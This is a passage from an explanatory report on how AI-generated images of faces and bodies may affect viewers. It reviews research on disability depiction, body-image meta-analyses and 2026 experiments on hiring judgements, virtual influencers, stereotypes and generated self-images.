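Many of the 103 participants in the 2026 study wanted the people in the pictures to "look" disabled. One explained a rating by writing, "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision." The lowest-rated picture without stereotypes showed a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store, and the main complaint was that the person did not look disabled enough. Some participants also wanted to see suffering. One rejected a man with epilepsy because he looked strong and confident.

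Others preferred pictures of people doing ordinary things, even if the disability was not visible. This view is closer to what disabled people said in earlier studies, but disabled people do not all agree. One interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful-looking picture because it did not show the anger and stress she experienced. The software that checked the pictures for stereotypes flagged the version she preferred as inviting pity, and she disagreed. Disabled people also disagree about whether pictures of people with depression should show them looking sad.

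Wodziński and colleagues argue that the difficulty may be impossible to solve fully for autism. Autism often has no visible features, so viewers can recognise an autistic person in a picture only by signs they already associate with autism, many of which are stereotypes. On this view, a generator that always makes autism recognisable will always draw a stereotype.

The argument is strongest for a single picture with no accompanying text. A caption can say that a woman buying bread has epilepsy, and Mack and colleagues point out that captions, gestures and details of disability culture can all convey a disability without depicting suffering. For example, a picture of someone using sign language shows that they are probably deaf and that they are having a conversation.

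A generator that returns several pictures can depict disability in more ways than one picture can. For "a disabled person", it could return a wheelchair user at work, a man signing to a friend, a woman with a white cane on a train and someone whose disability is not visible. Focus groups in Mack's 2024 study made a similar suggestion, that generators show varied pictures for each prompt. But a user who needs only one picture for a leaflet may still choose the wheelchair user. If most users do so, the pictures the public sees could be nearly as uniform as before, even though the generator's output is more varied.

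## What seeing idealised bodies does to a viewer

Critics who say that AI-generated bodies will harm viewers rely mostly on research about pictures of real people. Psychologists have shown volunteers magazine models, television actors and fitness posts for decades, and OpenAI cited some of this work when it warned about DALL·E 3. Researchers describe three ways such pictures could affect people. Viewers may compare themselves with the person in the picture, ordinary people may look plainer to them afterwards, and their idea of a normal body size may shift towards the sizes they have been seeing.

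### Comparing oneself with the person in the picture

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to evaluate themselves, and that they compare themselves with other people when they have no objective measure. A runner can time herself over a mile, but she has no such measure of whether her legs look good, so she compares them with other women's.

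An upward comparison is a comparison with someone who seems better off. It can inspire people, but Gerber and colleagues found in a 2018 review of more than 60 years of research that people usually rated themselves lower afterwards. Social media may make such comparisons more frequent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* (McComb, Vanman and Tobin, 2023) cites a study in which Facebook users made about three comparisons in 20 minutes. An older study found about one a day in ordinary life.

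In the 1999 book *Exacting Beauty*, Kevin Thompson and colleagues built comparison into the tripartite influence model, named after its three sources of pressure: parents, peers and the media. For a teenage girl, the model would run like this:

1. She sees slim women on Instagram, and her friends and parents praise people for losing weight.
2. She internalises the thin ideal, which means that she adopts it as her own standard.
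3. She compares her body with the bodies of people who fit that standard.
4. She notices the difference and becomes dissatisfied with her body.
5. She starts to diet in unhealthy ways. A boy with a muscular ideal might start an extreme training programme instead.

Someone can know about an ideal without adopting it. *The Influence of Sociocultural Factors on Body Image* (Cafri, Yamamiya and colleagues, 2005) therefore distinguishes between awareness of the thin ideal, internalisation of it and perceived pressure to be thin. Perceived pressure is close to an injunctive norm.

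Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023), in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, tested part of the model with 226 people, most of them recruited through Instagram. One group spent three minutes looking at 20 Instagram pictures of slim, athletic women and muscular, shirtless men. The other looked at 20 pictures of varied people, including some with acne, body hair or an amputated leg. Body dissatisfaction rose in the first group and fell in the second. As the model predicts, the effect depended on how strongly people tended to make upward comparisons and how far they had internalised the ideal.

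The researchers also expected comparisons of sexual attractiveness to explain how the pictures led to dissatisfaction, but their analysis did not support this. Both groups changed, so the difference between them combines the harm from idealised pictures with the benefit from varied ones.

### Judging other people after very attractive ones

In *Contrast Effects and Judgments of Physical Attractiveness* (1980), Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres asked male students in a dormitory to rate a photograph of an average-looking woman, described as a possible blind date for another resident. Men who were watching *Charlie's Angels*, a television series about three glamorous detectives, rated her as less attractive than comparable men who were not watching it.

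The men had chosen what to watch, so fans of the series may have had higher standards. But Kenrick and Gutierres found the effect again in laboratory experiments, where they controlled which pictures the men saw. The usual explanation is that people judge a face against the faces they have seen recently, much as a warm bath can feel cool after a sauna.

The contrast effect can put people at a disadvantage even if they never saw the attractive pictures themselves. A man who scrolls through pictures of models all evening may find a woman he meets the next day less attractive. But the dormitory ratings were collected while the programme was on, so they do not show that the effect would last until the next day. They also measured attractiveness, and a man can find a woman less attractive without thinking her face is abnormal.

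### Getting used to a body size

If you stare at a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. Visual adaptation to bodies may produce a similar aftereffect. According to one theory, norm-based coding, the brain registers body size through two opposed channels, one tuned to thin bodies and one to fat bodies. A body looks normal when both channels respond equally. After someone has seen many thin bodies, the thin channel responds less, so a body that used to look normal looks slightly heavy.

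Bould, Carnegie and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, tested whether seeing wider or narrower bodies changes how women see themselves. In their first study, 90 women aged 18 to 25 spent about 15 minutes on a memory task that used photographs of ten other women. A computer randomly assigned the participants to see the photographs unaltered, narrowed by about a sixth or widened by the same amount. They then looked in a mirror and rated their own size and how satisfied they were with it.

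Women who had seen the widened photographs judged other bodies to be smaller afterwards, and the three groups also differed in satisfaction with their own size (p = 0.046). The researchers then repeated the study with 91 women who were unusually dissatisfied with their bodies, 84 of whom came back the next day. The table shows these women's average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Photographs seen | Before | Straight after | Next day |
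|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed | 3.72 | 3.81 | 3.54 |
| Unaltered | 3.85 | 4.32 | 3.73 |
| Widened | 4.20 | 5.25 | 4.63 |

The narrowed photographs hardly changed the women's satisfaction, while the widened ones raised it by about one point. Bould and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been used to seeing very thin women, since more than half of the models in a study of internet images had a body mass index of 18 or less. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that seeing larger bodies can help than that seeing more thin ones does harm. If the result applies to image generators, replacing a varied set of photographs with slim generated people would lower viewers' satisfaction more than replacing one set of slim people with another.

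After 24 hours, the groups still differed in how they judged other people's bodies (p < 0.001), but no longer in how they judged their own size (p = 0.311). The difference in satisfaction remained (p = 0.032), but weakened when the researchers adjusted for age, BMI and symptoms of depression (p = 0.080). They did not check whether participants had guessed the purpose of the study.

People see images of bodies repeatedly in daily life, so Bould, Noonan and colleagues (2020), in *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception*, ran the week-long trial that PsyPost covered. They asked 93 women to do a five-minute task twice a day with pictures of thinner, average or heavier women, about 1,900 pictures each in total. The thinner and heavier pictures were subtler than before, and showed how women's bodies typically change with weight. The pictures did not reliably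 change how the women saw their own size, and made no detectable difference to how satisfied they were with it.

The pictures did change how participants saw other women. At the end of the week, participants sorted 90 pictures of women into underweight, overweight or neither. The group that had seen thinner bodies put about 6.4 fewer pictures in the underweight category, and 6.4 more in the overweight category, than the group that had seen average bodies. The "neither" category was therefore almost the same size in both groups, but it was shifted towards thinner bodies in the group that had seen them.

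This is a shift in what counts as normal, without the narrowing that critics of image generators predict. But the trial was not designed to detect narrowing, because each group saw bodies of only one size. A fair test would compare a uniform set of bodies with a varied one. The margins of error were about three pictures in each direction, so the trial could also have missed a small narrowing.

The same trial shows how adaptation can confuse a measurement. Participants adjusted a computer avatar until it matched their own body, and those who had seen pictures of thin bodies made it thinner than those who had seen heavier ones. Bould and colleagues think the avatar itself looked too large to the first group, so they slimmed it down. The result could be mistaken for a sign that they thought they had become thinner.

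### How large the effects are

Groesz, Levine and Murnen (2002) pooled 25 studies in *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* and found that women's body image was worse after they saw thin models than after they saw average-sized models, plus-size models or objects. Grabe, Ward and Hyde (2008) pooled 77 studies, including surveys as well as experiments, in *The role of the media in body image concerns among women*. They found average effects (Cohen's d) of 0.28 on body dissatisfaction, 0.39 on internalisation of the thin ideal and 0.30 on eating behaviour and beliefs.

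Later reviewers were more sceptical. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Ferguson, 2013) pooled more than 200 studies. The average correlation was only 0.07, but 0.26 among women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies, according to *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* (Jackson, Ye and colleagues, 2021). *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique* (Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) used only laboratory experiments that measured people before and after they saw the pictures. Body dissatisfaction increased by a negligible 0.03 on average, but by 0.34 in groups at risk of an eating disorder.

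Estimates have risen again with experiments on social media. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation*, by de Valle and colleagues (2021), gives the highest figure. McComb and colleagues pooled 48 studies that measured body image, mood, self-esteem or mental health, and found that the effect on body image was the largest of the four. The table shows the results on one scale, where a higher number means worse body image. The Ferguson figures were converted from correlations, so they are approximate. The two social media analyses used Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples.

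| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect | Vulnerable viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabe, Ward and Hyde | Experiments and surveys on mass media | 0.28 | |
| Ferguson | Experiments and surveys on media | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Hausenblas and colleagues | Laboratory experiments | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| de Valle and colleagues | Social media experiments | 0.61 | |
| McComb and colleagues | Social media experiments | 0.31 | |

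With an effect size of 0.03, about 51% of people who had not seen the pictures would feel better about their bodies than the average person who had. With an effect size of 0.61, 73% would. The 0.61 estimate is probably too high, because it fell when de Valle and colleagues removed outliers.

The newest meta-analysis, from 2026, covers fitspiration, posts that promote exercise and healthy eating through pictures of toned bodies. Valerie Gruest and Nathan Walter pooled 26 experiments with 6,111 people. According to their publisher's summary, *‘Fitspiration’ posts may do more harm than good for young adults*, people who saw the posts compared themselves with others more and had a worse body image, but the summary does not give the size of the effect. Results still vary between experiments. In *Inspiration for Perspiration?*, two experiments with 213 and 375 women found that fitspiration had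 no short-term effect on body satisfaction, compared with travel pictures.

### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is that experiments use different control pictures. If a group that sees swimwear models feels worse than a group that sees living rooms, the cause could be the models' thinness, their beautiful faces or having to think about bodies at all. Bould and colleagues counted 75 studies, out of the 80 that Grabe and colleagues pooled, that had no control group or used neutral pictures.

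The results can even reverse when experimenters change only a model's weight. Bould and colleagues describe a small experiment in which participants rated themselves as less attractive after seeing a Kraft cheese advert edited to make the model look overweight. But the experimenters had not measured how participants felt beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The meta-analyses also give conflicting results on how the choice of control pictures changes the effect. McComb and colleagues found a larger effect when the control group saw neutral content (0.27) than when it saw people who seemed worse off (0.16), although the comparison with worse-off people should produce the bigger difference. De Valle and colleagues found an effect of 0.68 when the control group saw other pictures of people's appearance, slightly larger than when it saw unrelated content.

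The size of the effect also depends on how it is calculated. In the table from the 2018 experiment, the group that saw narrowed photographs hardly changed, while the other groups became more satisfied. Looking only at the first group's change would show almost no effect, but comparing the groups afterwards would show a clear one. Hausenblas and colleagues analysed changes from before to after, which may help explain why their average is so low.

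Participants may also guess the hypothesis. A woman who rates her body, looks at 20 fitness models and then rates her body again can easily work out what the researchers expect, and may answer accordingly. Jackson and colleagues took unusual care to prevent this in their experiment on the A4 challenge, a Chinese social media trend in which women try to hide their waist behind a sheet of paper 21 cm wide. They told 205 female students that they were taking part in three separate studies, and put a reaction-time task between the two sets of questions about their bodies.

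One group saw pictures of ten thin women passing the challenge, a second saw the same women holding the sheet like an exam paper, and a third saw average-sized women holding it that way. Average dissatisfaction changed by less than half a point on a 20-point scale in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that a few pictures of thin people do not upset most women, although these pictures were small, black and white, and of fellow students, which made them much less glamorous than Instagram.

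Publication bias probably inflates the averages as well, because journals are more likely to publish a small study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. McComb and colleagues corrected for this with trim and fill, a method that assumes the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the true average and adds the ones that seem to be missing. It added nine studies and reduced the overall effect across all outcomes from 0.24 to 0.18. The correction is uncertain, because another of their tests found no clear sign of bias.

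Short exposure could push the estimates in the opposite direction. In *An Olympian scientist explains why online fitness content can be dangerous*, Gruest told Scientific American that the experiments showed people something like 10 to 27 pictures, which someone can scroll through in a minute. Small effects might build up over years, or people might get used to the pictures. Bould and colleagues found no build-up in dissatisfaction in a week-long trial, but they used plain photographs in a memory task, without the captions, likes and familiar faces of a social media feed.

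Surveys cover ordinary use over longer periods, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in their results. Saiphoo and Vahedi (2019), in *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between social media use*, pooled surveys of 36,552 people and found a correlation of about 0.17 between social media use and body image problems. People who already worry about their bodies may spend more time on Instagram, which would produce a correlation even if Instagram did no harm. Studies that follow the same people over time provide better evidence about which comes first. De Valle and colleagues pooled ten such samples and found a correlation of only 0.08. These studies measured social media use in general, much of which doesn't involve idealised bodies, so they may understate the effect of the pictures themselves.

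Given these biases, a short session with idealised pictures probably lowers the average young woman's body satisfaction by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, compared with neutral pictures. In the first Bould experiment, where the standard deviation was about 2, that would be 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. No meta-analysis cited here supports a large average effect that lasts for months.

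### Who is most affected

The average effect can be small even when a minority of viewers are affected much more. If a fifth of viewers experienced an effect of 0.54, Ferguson's figure for dissatisfied women, and everyone else experienced one of 0.04, the average would be 0.14, which is Ferguson's overall figure.

The most consistent finding is that people who are already unhappy with their bodies react more strongly. Ferguson found this, as did Hausenblas and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of the three groups in their experiment. Among women who saw the A4 challenge, those with more long-standing dissatisfaction felt worse afterwards, even after adjusting for how they had felt just before. The other two groups did not show this pattern. They analysed each group separately, which gives weaker evidence than directly testing whether the groups differed.

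Some viewers may even feel better. A picture of a slim model may remind a thin woman that she fits the ideal. If so, the same picture could harm people who are already struggling while helping those who need it least.

Self-esteem and habits of comparison also seem to matter. Price, Pink and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Esteem, But Not Age, Moderates the Influence of Viewing Social Media*, found that women's self-esteem, not their age, affected how they reacted to pictures on social media. In *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use* (2025), the reactions of 327 college women to pictures of fit, thin and plus-size women depended on how much they compared themselves with influencers, not on how much they used Instagram. Time online may therefore be a poor guide to who is at risk.

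The evidence on age and weight is less clear. Groesz and colleagues found stronger effects in participants under 19, but McComb and colleagues found no effect of age. The average ages in McComb and colleagues' studies ranged only from 15 to 34, so they could say little about older people. Scimex's *Social media diet could lead to eating disorders*, a summary of a review of 50 studies, lists a high BMI as a risk factor, while Gruest and Walter found broadly similar effects across BMI levels.

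### What is known about men

Most of the evidence comes from women. *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image* (2025) covers 38 of the experiments that de Valle and colleagues analysed, and most of the 38 recruited only women. Three quarters of the participants in McComb and colleagues' studies were women.

Men seem to react much as women do, but the results are imprecise. McComb and colleagues found no relation between the share of women in a study and the size of its effect, and Gruest and Walter reported similar patterns across gender. But comparing studies by their share of women is a weak test, because few studies included many men. In an experiment by Castellanos Silva and Steins, idealised pictures significantly worsened women's mood. Men's mood moved in the same direction, but the experiment included only 40 men, too few to detect a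 modest effect.

Adaptation also affects how people see men's bodies. Bould and colleagues cite two studies in which men and women were more likely to judge an overweight man's weight as normal and healthy after looking at photographs of obese men.

### How far researchers have studied disabled viewers

The meta-analyses compared viewers by features such as age, gender, BMI and existing worries about their bodies. Their published summaries give no separate results for disabled people. McComb and colleagues also excluded studies of clinical populations, which may have left out some disabled participants.

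Results from non-disabled students may not apply to everyone. A man who uses a wheelchair might feel further from the muscular ideal than other men do, or he might have rejected that ideal long ago. The adaptation experiments varied only how heavy bodies looked, so they don't show whether seeing only two-armed people makes a person with one arm look stranger. Castellanos Silva and Steins included people with amputated legs in their varied pictures, but they also included larger bodies, acne and body hair, so it is unclear which of these helped.

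Festinger thought that people prefer to compare themselves with others who are similar, and cannot judge themselves accurately against people who are very different. An unflattering comparison with a slim model might discourage a non-disabled woman, but a woman with one arm who never sees anyone like her might have nobody suitable to compare herself to.

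## Experiments that show people generated faces and bodies

Researchers only recently began testing how viewers react to generated people, and most of the experiments appeared in 2026. They typically showed participants a few pictures and measured their reactions immediately afterward. Some study how viewers judge other people, others how viewers feel about their own bodies, and others what viewers assume about race, gender and work.

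### Judging job candidates after seeing generated faces

Alvero and colleagues followed their audit of 27 generators with an experiment on hiring. They asked 570 American adults to judge applicants for a job as a "Customer Success Associate". Each profile had a face and written qualifications but no name. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how hireable and how trustworthy each applicant seemed, and decided whether to advance the applicant to an interview. The experiment ran in this order:

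1. Everyone rated the same four applicants, which showed how strict each participant was.
2. A computer randomly put each participant into one of three groups.
3. Everyone rated 20 more profiles. Twelve were the same for all three groups and had photographs of real people. The other eight had the same qualifications in every group but different faces. One group saw unaltered photographs, one saw retouched versions of those photographs, and one saw AI-generated faces that other volunteers had rated as very attractive.

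The table shows how each group judged the twelve shared applicants.

| Judgement of the same twelve real applicants | After unaltered photographs | After retouched photographs | After generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability (1–7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

The group that saw generated faces gave the real applicants lower marks on all three measures, while seeing retouched photographs made almost no difference. After Alvero and colleagues adjusted for how strict each participant was, the group that saw generated faces rated applicants 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 lower on trustworthiness than the group that saw unaltered photographs. The generated-face group advanced an average of 8.7 of the twelve applicants, compared with 9.3 for the unaltered-photograph group.

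This effect is small. The odds of an interview (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 23% lower, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.15. It would rarely matter for a very strong or very weak applicant, but it could decide the outcome for a borderline one.

The researchers registered their plan before the main data collection, and the results held when they left out participants who gave every applicant the same score. But the p-values for hireability (0.042) and interviews (0.037) are just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a repeat of the experiment might not find both effects. The result for trustworthiness is stronger (p = 0.007). Everyone in the third group saw the same eight generated faces, so something peculiar to those faces could have produced the results.

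### Beauty or artificiality

The experiment shows that these eight faces changed later judgements but not why, because they differed from the photographs in several ways. Other volunteers had rated them 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness on average, compared with 2.99 for the real faces, and had identified them as AI-generated 79% of the time. The two sets also differed in ethnicity. The photographs included two White, two Black and two East Asian people, while the generated set included two Indian and two Brazilian people and no one described as White.

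The retouching was too slight to settle the question. The researchers smoothed and brightened the skin to match the one-tap button in Facetune, a photo-editing app, but did not change the shape of the face. This raised the score from one of their programs by about 0.13 on a five-point scale, and nobody rated the retouched faces for attractiveness. The generated faces scored 2.76 points higher for attractiveness than the real ones on a seven-point scale. The result suggests that light retouching does little harm to other applicants, but very attractive real people might have had the same effect as the generated faces.

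If beauty was the cause, it probably worked through the contrast effect. The halo effect may have added to it, since an applicant who looks plainer may also seem less capable. Ratings of the eight profiles themselves fit this account. Participants rated them as slightly more hireable (by 0.16 points) and more trustworthy (by 0.13) with a generated face than with an unaltered photograph, but were not significantly more likely to offer them an interview.

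If artificiality was the cause, participants who noticed fake faces among the applicants may have become suspicious of the rest, which would explain why the clearest drop was in trustworthiness. But suspicious participants should have trusted the applicants with generated faces least, and participants rated those applicants slightly more trustworthy than the same profiles with real faces.

An experiment on profile pictures also gives slight evidence against artificiality as the explanation. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 817 American adults either professional headshots or AI-generated headshots of the same people. Participants thought the generated pictures were of higher quality, but on average they did not find the people in them significantly more or less trustworthy or socially attractive, which usually means likeable rather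 than good-looking. The researchers did not test whether seeing the pictures changed how participants judged other people, which is the effect that matters in the hiring experiment.

The timing of the effect doesn't clearly support either explanation. A contrast effect should be strongest for an applicant who appears right after a very attractive face, and suspicion should grow as more fake faces appear. Alvero and colleagues found no significant sign of either pattern, although an experiment of this size could easily miss one. The drop was larger among men than among women, but the difference was not statistically significant.

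A further experiment could separate the two causes by using four sets of faces: attractive real, ordinary real, attractive generated and ordinary generated. If beauty is responsible, photographs of fashion models should lower the marks of later applicants as much as equally attractive generated faces do. If artificiality is responsible, ordinary generated faces should lower them too.

If beauty causes the effect, generators could avoid it by drawing more ordinary faces, but this would not help if artificiality is the cause. If beauty is the cause, an employer who illustrates a recruitment website with photographs of models has the same problem without using AI.

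If beauty is the cause, everyday generated pictures are also likely to have a smaller effect. Volunteers in the audit rated faces from 23 generators, and no generator averaged more than 5.16 out of 7. Most averaged below 4.7, compared with 5.75 in the hiring experiment. But people often generate several pictures and keep the best one, so the faces the public sees may be more attractive than the average output.

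### Virtual influencers and women's body image

A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character with a social media account run as if the character were a real person. In a 2026 experiment published in the journal *Body Image*, Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues tested whether virtual influencers affect women as human influencers do. The 303 participants, adult women of different ages, saw Instagram photographs of human influencers, matched pictures of AI-generated influencers, or pictures of homes.

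Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* that virtual influencers "may take a similar toll" on body image to human ones. Women who saw either kind of influencer became modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than women who saw homes. Neither kind changed women's satisfaction with their faces or their interest in cosmetic surgery.

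Despite the similar results, virtual influencers could be somewhat more or less harmful than human ones, because an experiment this size can miss a real difference. If the women were divided evenly, each group had about 100 people, which gives only a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A difference that large would exceed most estimates of the whole effect of idealised pictures.

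The comparison with homes also does not show exactly what lowered the women's satisfaction, a problem shared by the older experiments with neutral control pictures. A fourth group that saw ordinary women would help show how much of the effect comes from the influencers' idealised looks.

If the two kinds of influencer have about the same effect, replacing a human influencer with a virtual one would make little difference to viewers. The harm would come from extra exposure, since companies can create virtual influencers cheaply and people may therefore see more idealised bodies. Katy Bruchmann, who runs a laboratory on social comparison at Santa Clara University, told Axios that a company could use the same AI influencer to sell a drink in Brazil one day and a T-shirt in Tokyo the next.

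The women who saw virtual influencers felt worse about their bodies but not about their faces. The lack of an effect on facial satisfaction also matters because the best evidence about the newest generators concerns faces.

*Filtering Trust* (2026) reports a second experiment, in which 296 women who regularly used social media answered two questionnaires about body image, rated ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators, and then answered the questionnaires again. Their satisfaction fell on both questionnaires (p < 0.001), whether or not the researchers had told them that AI was involved. The experiment had no comparison group that saw other pictures.

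Without a group that saw, say, landscapes, we cannot tell how much of the fall came from the pictures and how much from answering the same questions twice or guessing the hypothesis. The fall is consistent with the modest effect that Tian, Harriger and colleagues found, but adds little independent evidence of its size.

In a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Popa found that virtual influencers who looked very human lowered women's self-esteem about their appearance and made them more dissatisfied with their bodies. They also made women more likely to say they would buy something. Popa attributed these effects partly to women comparing themselves with the influencer and feeling further from their own ideal. If the finding about purchases holds up, advertisers would have a commercial reason to keep using influencers who make women feel worse about their bodies.

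Lin and Bi (2026), in *Designed to Inspire or to Compare?*, showed 174 women in the United States simulated posts by virtual influencers. The influencer's body shape and the signs of wealth in the posts jointly influenced how far the women internalised the ideal. This suggests that a body's effect on viewers may depend on its setting. A text-to-image model can draw a slim woman on a yacht or the same woman at a bus stop, and the two pictures could have different effects.

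### Assumptions about race, gender and work

The hiring experiment measured how people judge individuals. Other researchers have tested whether generated pictures change what people assume about whole groups.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four studies on bias about race and gender. In each, participants looked at six AI-generated pictures, answered a few questions about each one and then answered a general question. Some saw pictures from SDXL that were all of one type, such as six white people in one study and six bearded Middle Eastern men in another. Others saw pictures from SDXL-Inc, a version whose pictures show more varied people. In the study where the SDXL pictures showed only white people, the SDXL-Inc pictures showed one person from each of six racial groups.

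The researchers also asked each general question of 135 people who had seen no pictures. This let them tell whether uniform pictures increased bias or varied pictures reduced it, which comparing the two directly could not show. Compared with seeing no pictures, the varied pictures reduced bias on all four questions. The uniform pictures increased it on three and had no significant effect on the other.

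These results support the critics of image generators more than most of the evidence on body image does. They show that seeing a uniform set of generated people can strengthen a stereotype and that seeing a varied set can weaken it. But participants answered the general question soon after seeing the six pictures, so their answers may partly reflect fresh memories of the pictures. Some may also have treated the pictures as a hint about the expected answer. The studies do not show whether the change would last until the next day, or through a week of seeing other people.

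Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found a similar effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They asked people to look at a group of faces and pick the person most likely to be a financial manager, then showed them Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men. When participants chose again, they picked white men about six percentage points more often. People who saw abstract patterns instead of the managers showed no such change.

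This experiment comes closer to measuring a descriptive norm than the body image studies do, because a belief about who usually does a job is a belief about what is common. But a person may learn from generated pictures that managers tend to be white men without learning anything about how heavy people usually are. People may also rely on pictures more for their idea of a manager than for their idea of a body, since they see hundreds of real bodies every week and many have never met a financial manager.

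Viewers may be less critical of some generated pictures than others. Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, found that AI-generated portraits of people in science and technology jobs showed almost only white men, who tended to be older. They then showed 495 people pictures of either college students or older people, and said either that AI had made the pictures or that humans had.

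Participants thought the pictures of students were less biased when they believed AI had made them. That belief did not have the same effect for pictures of older people, and participants reported more moral outrage when they thought AI had made those. If this pattern is general, viewers may be slow to notice that generators draw mostly young people, because they seem to assume that a machine is impartial when it depicts the young. The researchers did not test that directly.

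### Looking at an improved version of oneself

People can also compare themselves with generated pictures of their own faces. Psychologists often explain the possible harm with self-discrepancy theory, which says that people become distressed when who they think they are differs from who they would like to be. A flattering picture of oneself, with one's own hair and eyes, looks more attainable than a picture of a film star, which may be easy to dismiss.

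*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviews the research on this idea. A search of two databases found 624 records, but only eight studies met the review's criteria. These covered filters that edit photographs, filters that alter live video, 3D avatars made from scans of the user's body, and cartoon avatars such as Apple's Memoji. None of these is quite the same as asking an image generator for a new portrait, and several are much less flexible.

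Only one of the eight reports was a standalone randomised experiment, though another combined three experiments with a survey. In the randomised experiment, people who saw themselves through a slimming filter compared themselves more than people who saw someone else through one. The researchers linked the filter to a stronger wish to lose weight and to more negative attitudes towards fat people, partly through a preoccupation with flaws typical of body dysmorphic disorder. The effect on attitudes is the most relevant to norms because it concerns how people judge others' bodies, not just their own.

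Three experiments in one report tested virtual make-up and "mirrors" that alter a live image. These tools changed the gap between how attractive people felt and how attractive they wanted to be, but the direction and size of the change depended on how people felt about their looks beforehand. An average across all users could therefore hide harm to some people and benefit to others.

The purpose of the picture also seemed to matter. In a survey of 536 people who used live filters, those who used them to look like their ideal selves tended to accept themselves less, while those who used them to show themselves as they are, or to turn into something different, tended to accept themselves more. Participants chose their own filters, so the survey cannot show that the filters caused the difference. In another of the eight studies, people working together through avatars had much higher self-esteem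 than people using ordinary video (d = 1.05), perhaps because an avatar hides the person's face.

None of the eight studies measured positive body image, such as appreciation of what one's body can do. Researchers treat this as more than the absence of dissatisfaction, since a woman can wish she were thinner and still respect her body. That respect may protect her from comparing herself with a flattering picture. Because the studies did not measure it, Soman and colleagues could not say whether it does so when the picture is of her.

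Image generators could have a stronger effect than filters because they can change much more. A filter may smooth someone's skin, but a generator can redraw a portrait with a different jaw or a slimmer waist. ChatGPT gave the one-armed swimmer Jess Smith a second arm. A direct test would ask people to upload a photograph, randomly return either the original or a generated portrait, and measure how they feel about their looks immediately afterwards and a week later.

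### Why a survey of Mexican children cannot show cause

One study of generated self-images found a much stronger association between using AI image tools and body dissatisfaction than these experiments would suggest. López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García (2026), in *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, surveyed 302 children aged 6 to 12 in Mexico City and Guadalajara who used filters, avatars or similar AI tools at least once a week. Children who used these tools more tended to be less satisfied with their bodies (r = −0.42). On a scale from 1 to 4, average satisfaction was 3.0 in the lowest-use group, 2.7 in the middle group and 2.1 in the highest-use group.

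A correlation of this size means about 18% of the variation in satisfaction is associated with variation in use. The correlation is more than twice the 0.17 that researchers found by pooling surveys of social media use and body image. But this study measured everything only once, so it cannot show which came first. For example, a girl who already dislikes her nose might use a filter to make it smaller.

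Other factors could also explain the association. The researchers did not record the children's family income, total screen time, body mass index or stage of puberty. They list age, sex and school level as control variables, but the main regression they report appears to contain only two predictors, the use of AI tools and parents' involvement. Its F statistic has 2 and 299 degrees of freedom, as expected with 302 children and two predictors. Age may therefore explain part of the association, since a 12-year-old going through puberty may both use more apps and feel less comfortable with her body than a 6-year-old.

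Another problem is that the questionnaires overlap. The one on exposure to AI tools also covers how much the child likes and identifies with the generated picture, and the one on self-image includes questions about identifying with digital versions of oneself. A child who prefers her avatar to her own face may therefore get a high exposure score partly because she is unhappy with her face, even if she doesn't use the tools often. This could strengthen or weaken the correlation, depending on how the researchers scored each answer.

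López López and colleagues also describe parents' involvement as protective, because children whose parents supervised and discussed their use were more satisfied with their bodies. To show that parents buffer the effect of AI tools, the researchers would need to find a weaker link between use and dissatisfaction in families with more involved parents. They planned to test this, but they report only separate associations for use and for parents' involvement. Parents who talk with their children about filters may be more supportive in general, which could explain why their children were more satisfied.

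The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause. Following the same children over several years would help to show whether heavier use comes before a fall in satisfaction. A randomized experiment could go further, but it would be better done with adults, because it would be hard to justify giving six-year-olds flattering portraits that might make them unhappy.

### Generated pictures of disabled people

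None of these experiments tested how pictures of disabled people affect viewers. Mack and colleagues asked 103 people how well generated pictures represented people with various conditions, but did not test whether the pictures changed how they thought of disabled people. Alvero and colleagues reported their participants' age, gender, race and whom they were attracted to, but not whether they were disabled, so their results cannot show whether disabled people react differently.

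Researchers could fairly easily adapt AlDahoul and colleagues' design to study disability. One group would see six generated images of wheelchair users who look sad or lonely. Another would see six images of disabled people with different conditions doing ordinary things, such as cooking or commuting. A third would see no images. The researchers could then ask all three groups how common different disabilities are and how warm and competent they consider disabled people to be.

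The hiring task would be a useful addition because politeness may affect the answers. Participants could see one of the two sets of pictures, then judge the same real applicants, some of whom mention a disability in their profile. If the sad pictures reduced the share of disabled applicants who got an interview but did not change the share for other applicants, that would be direct evidence that stereotyped pictures can harm people who do not appear in them.

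## How images change shared norms about bodies

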